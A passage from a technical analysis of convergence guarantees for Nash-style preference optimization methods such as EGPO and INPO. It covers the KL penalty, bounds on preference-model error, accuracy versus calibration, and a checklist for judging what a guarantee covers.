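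Most of this number is an artifact of the proof. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) analyzes a method for general zero-sum games that includes EGPO with exact updates as a special case. Its step size can be as large as 1/(β + 2‖A‖), where ‖A‖ is the largest entry of the payoff table. Win rates never exceed one, so the step size can be almost 1/2 however many responses there are. Zhou and colleagues instead bound the payoff table by |Y|, the largest possible sum of a row. In their simulations with 10 responses and β = 0.1, EGPO converged at a step size of 0.1, about twice what their theorem permits, which suggests that the stricter limit is unnecessary.

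The next table compares guarantees for a duality gap of 0.1 in the original game, all with exact updates.

| Guarantee | Policy it covers | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Average iterate | 207,000 |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Average iterate | 41,000 |
| EGPO, analysis by Cen and colleagues | Last iterate | 1.8 million |
| EGPO, analysis by Zhou and colleagues | Last iterate | More than 10⁴⁵⁸ |

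The 1.8 million updates are needed mostly because β is so small. If a developer accepts the regularized game with β = 0.1 as the target, the result of Cen and colleagues implies that about 160 exact updates are enough for a regularized duality gap of 0.1. This number depends on the KL divergence between the starting policy and the regularized equilibrium, not on the length of the responses. If training starts from the reference policy, that divergence is at most 1/(2β), or 5 nats.

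### The penalties that developers use

Developers choose much larger values of β than the theorem for the original game requires. Zhou and colleagues used β = 0.1 for their language model. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* used values from 0.0025 down to 0.000625 for INPO and DENPO with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The table shows β times the opponent's KL divergence from the reference policy, which is how much the penalty can add to the bound on the opponent's win rate. The first column of results is for an opponent that can give any text, with a uniform reference policy. The second is for an opponent that always gives the same ordinary 100-token answer, assuming the reference policy gives each token a probability of one half. The third is for an opponent that keeps the best tenth of the reference policy's answers.

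| β | Any text (1,037 nats) | One ordinary answer (69 nats) | Best tenth (2.3 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 104 | 6.9 | 0.23 |
| 0.0025 | 2.6 | 0.17 | 0.006 |
| 0.000625 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 0.000024 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.00006 |

An entry of 0.5 or more makes the bound uninformative unless the trained policy is far from the reference policy. All three values of β used in practice are therefore too large to guarantee anything against an opponent that can produce any text. But with β = 0.0025, the penalty adds almost nothing to the error against an opponent that stays close to the reference policy.

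### From accuracy to preference error

With 1,000 equally likely responses, Hosseini and colleagues' Best-of-Nash bound, 3 δ_ref C_all, is informative only if the root-mean-square error δ_ref is below 1/3,000.

The matching lower bound applies to errors up to 0.00047 in this case. At that error, no method that uses only P̂ can guarantee a duality gap below 1/6. An average error below 0.05 percentage points can therefore lower the win rate by 8 points in the worst case.

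Published evaluations usually report something other than the preference error. *RewardBench 2* (2025) scores reward models by accuracy, the share of cases in which the model picks the right answer. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) distinguishes such verdicts from the share of annotators who prefer each answer, which is what the preference game needs. If 70% of people prefer y to y', a model that predicts 51% gives the right verdict but is off by 0.19. A model that predicts exactly 70% for every such pair has no preference error, yet its verdicts match individual annotators only 70% of the time.

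Accuracy does give a lower bound on the error. Suppose that P̂ picks the minority's choice on a share q of the pairs, and that the majority's margin on those pairs is at least m. P̂ is then off by at least m on each of them, so

δ_ref ≥ m√q.

With a margin of 0.1, an accuracy of 90% implies an error of at least 0.032. The bound for 1,000 responses is then at least 95, although a duality gap cannot exceed 1. To get δ_ref below 1/3,000, the model could give at most one wrong verdict in 90,000 pairs, an accuracy of about 99.999%. Even that would not be enough, because the probabilities could still be wrong when the verdicts are right.

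Calibration is closer to what the bound requires, but it still isn't enough. A model is calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives the first answer a 70% chance of winning, the first answer wins 70%, and likewise for every other prediction. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests this property for reward models on RewardBench 2. If the first answer always wins on half of the pairs and always loses on the other half, a model that predicts 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but wrong by 0.5 on every pair.

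A developer can estimate δ_ref directly by asking two randomly chosen people to judge each pair. Let I₁ be 1 if the first person prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise, and define I₂ the same way for the second person. Because the two judgments are independent, the average of (P̂ − I₁)(P̂ − I₂) is an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error. If most pairs are close to ties, about 60,000 pairs are enough to reduce the standard error of this estimate to 0.032², or about 0.001. Reducing it to (1/3,000)² would take five trillion pairs.

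### Bounds for fewer opponents

Most of these problems come from allowing opponents that can produce any text, and a developer may not care about every such opponent. A guarantee that covers only opponents near the reference policy is weaker but can be informative.

For a policy π, let C(π) be the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over its own responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Δ(π', π) ≤ δ_ref √(C(π') C(π)).

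The opponent who keeps the best tenth has a C of 10. But the trained policy also appears in the formula, and its C is at least e raised to its KL divergence from the reference policy. At 10 nats that is about 22,000, so the square root of the product of the two C values is at least 469. A small β reduces the bias from the penalty, but it also lets the policy move to responses on which nobody has checked P̂.

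If annotators make new comparisons between answers from the trained policy and answers from the reference policy, the factor for the trained policy disappears. A root-mean-square error of 0.032 on these pairs then adds at most 0.032 × √10 ≈ 0.10. With β = 0.0025 and a policy 10 nats from the reference, the penalty term is 0.0025 × (2.3 − 10) ≈ −0.02. The opponent therefore wins at most 50% + 10% − 2% = 58% of the time, plus the solver's error.

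This bound would be informative to a developer, but it doesn't yet include the solver's error. None of the language-model experiments discussed so far reports that error, and the sampling formula for it is unreliable at such a small β.

Counting only plausible responses also shrinks the problem. Zhou and colleagues restrict their game to meaningful responses, which they approximate by sampling each token from the ten most likely at a high temperature. With 100 tokens, this still allows up to 10¹⁰⁰ responses, or 230 nats, and the β for a duality gap of 0.1 rises only to 0.00011.

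Grouping near-duplicates helps much more. If every plausible answer has nearly the same win rates as one of 1,000 representatives, the required β is 0.0036, slightly more than the 0.0025 used in practice. The earlier result on near-duplicates shows that the guarantee for the representatives also covers the other answers, though it is slightly weaker for them.

This argument makes the penalty harmless at realistic values, but it does not solve the coverage problem. If the 1,000 groups are equally likely, δ_ref must still be below 1/3,000. The argument also assumes that implausible text never beats the policy. Human judges would probably reject gibberish, but a learned judge might not, and the data lack the comparisons that could settle this.

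### Bounds as a way to compare methods

A bound that is too large to certify a model can still help a researcher choose between algorithms. Zhou and colleagues use bounds this way in a table that compares EGPO with seven other methods. The table lists how many iterations are sufficient to reach a duality gap of ε in the original game. Up to logarithmic factors, this number is proportional to 1/ε for EGPO and ONPO, and to 1/ε² for SPPO. The table also shows which guarantees cover the last iterate and which account for noise.

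The qualitative information is useful whatever the constants are. For example, a method without a last-iterate guarantee may cycle, and a developer can test for that. The ranking by rates is less reliable. The table's 1/ε for EGPO leaves out the step size, which depends on |Y| in the EGPO theorem. Even with the better constants from Cen and colleagues, EGPO needs about nine times as many updates as multiplicative weights to reach a duality gap of 0.1. Its faster rate leads to fewer updates only for smaller target gaps. The two guarantees also cover different policies.

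A better bound also doesn't imply better performance. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, ordinary mirror descent, which updates the policy without EGPO's lookahead, performed about as well as EGPO at larger values of β, even though its guarantee is much weaker.

Lower bounds need the same caution. For INPO with β = 0.0025, the lower bound in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* gives a game in which even 10⁴¹ samples are too few. Yet three iterations with that β produced INPO's best result with Llama, a clear improvement on the untrained model. The results are compatible because the theorem only shows that INPO can fail in one specially constructed game, where the important responses are extremely rare. It doesn't predict how often such failures happen.

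### Questions to ask about a guarantee

Six questions help to establish what a claimed guarantee covers. EGPO's guarantee for the original game serves as the example for most of them.

1. Which game does it cover? The theorem covers the original game, but only with a β of about 0.000024 at the scale above. For the β of 0.1 in the language-model run, only the guarantee for the regularized game is relevant.

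2. Which iterate does it cover? EGPO's guarantee is for the last iterate, so it applies to the policy that developers deploy.

3. Which opponents does it cover? The theorem allows any response. Some guarantees limit how far opponents can be from the reference policy, but the limit may be very loose. The main theorem of *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* allows log-ratios of at least 1/β, which is 400 nats for β = 0.0025.

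4. Whose preferences does it use? Zhou and colleagues treat a fine-tuned Gemma model as the ground truth, so their analysis has no term for preference-model error. A claim about human preferences would have to add one.

5. Are the updates exact? The theorem for the original game assumes that they are. For the regularized game, Zhou and colleagues allow independent noise that averages to zero, which adds up to 4σ² ln(3|Y|)/β to the KL divergence, where σ² measures the noise in each estimated win rate. To keep this below 0.01 nats with β = 0.1 and 100-token responses, a developer would need about a million comparisons per response in every update. The result doesn't cover repeated errors in the same direction, such as those of a network that cannot represent the update. Tiapkin and colleagues include a term for such errors, but their guarantee for plain self-play requires β to be large enough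 relative to constants that depend on the network.

6. How large are the constants? A rate such as 1/√T leaves them out. The main theorem of *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* states its constants, so a developer can calculate them. With β = 0.0025 and the most favorable values for the other quantities, the bound on the average error per round falls below 1 only after about 10¹⁹ rounds. The language-model experiments in the same paper ran for three.
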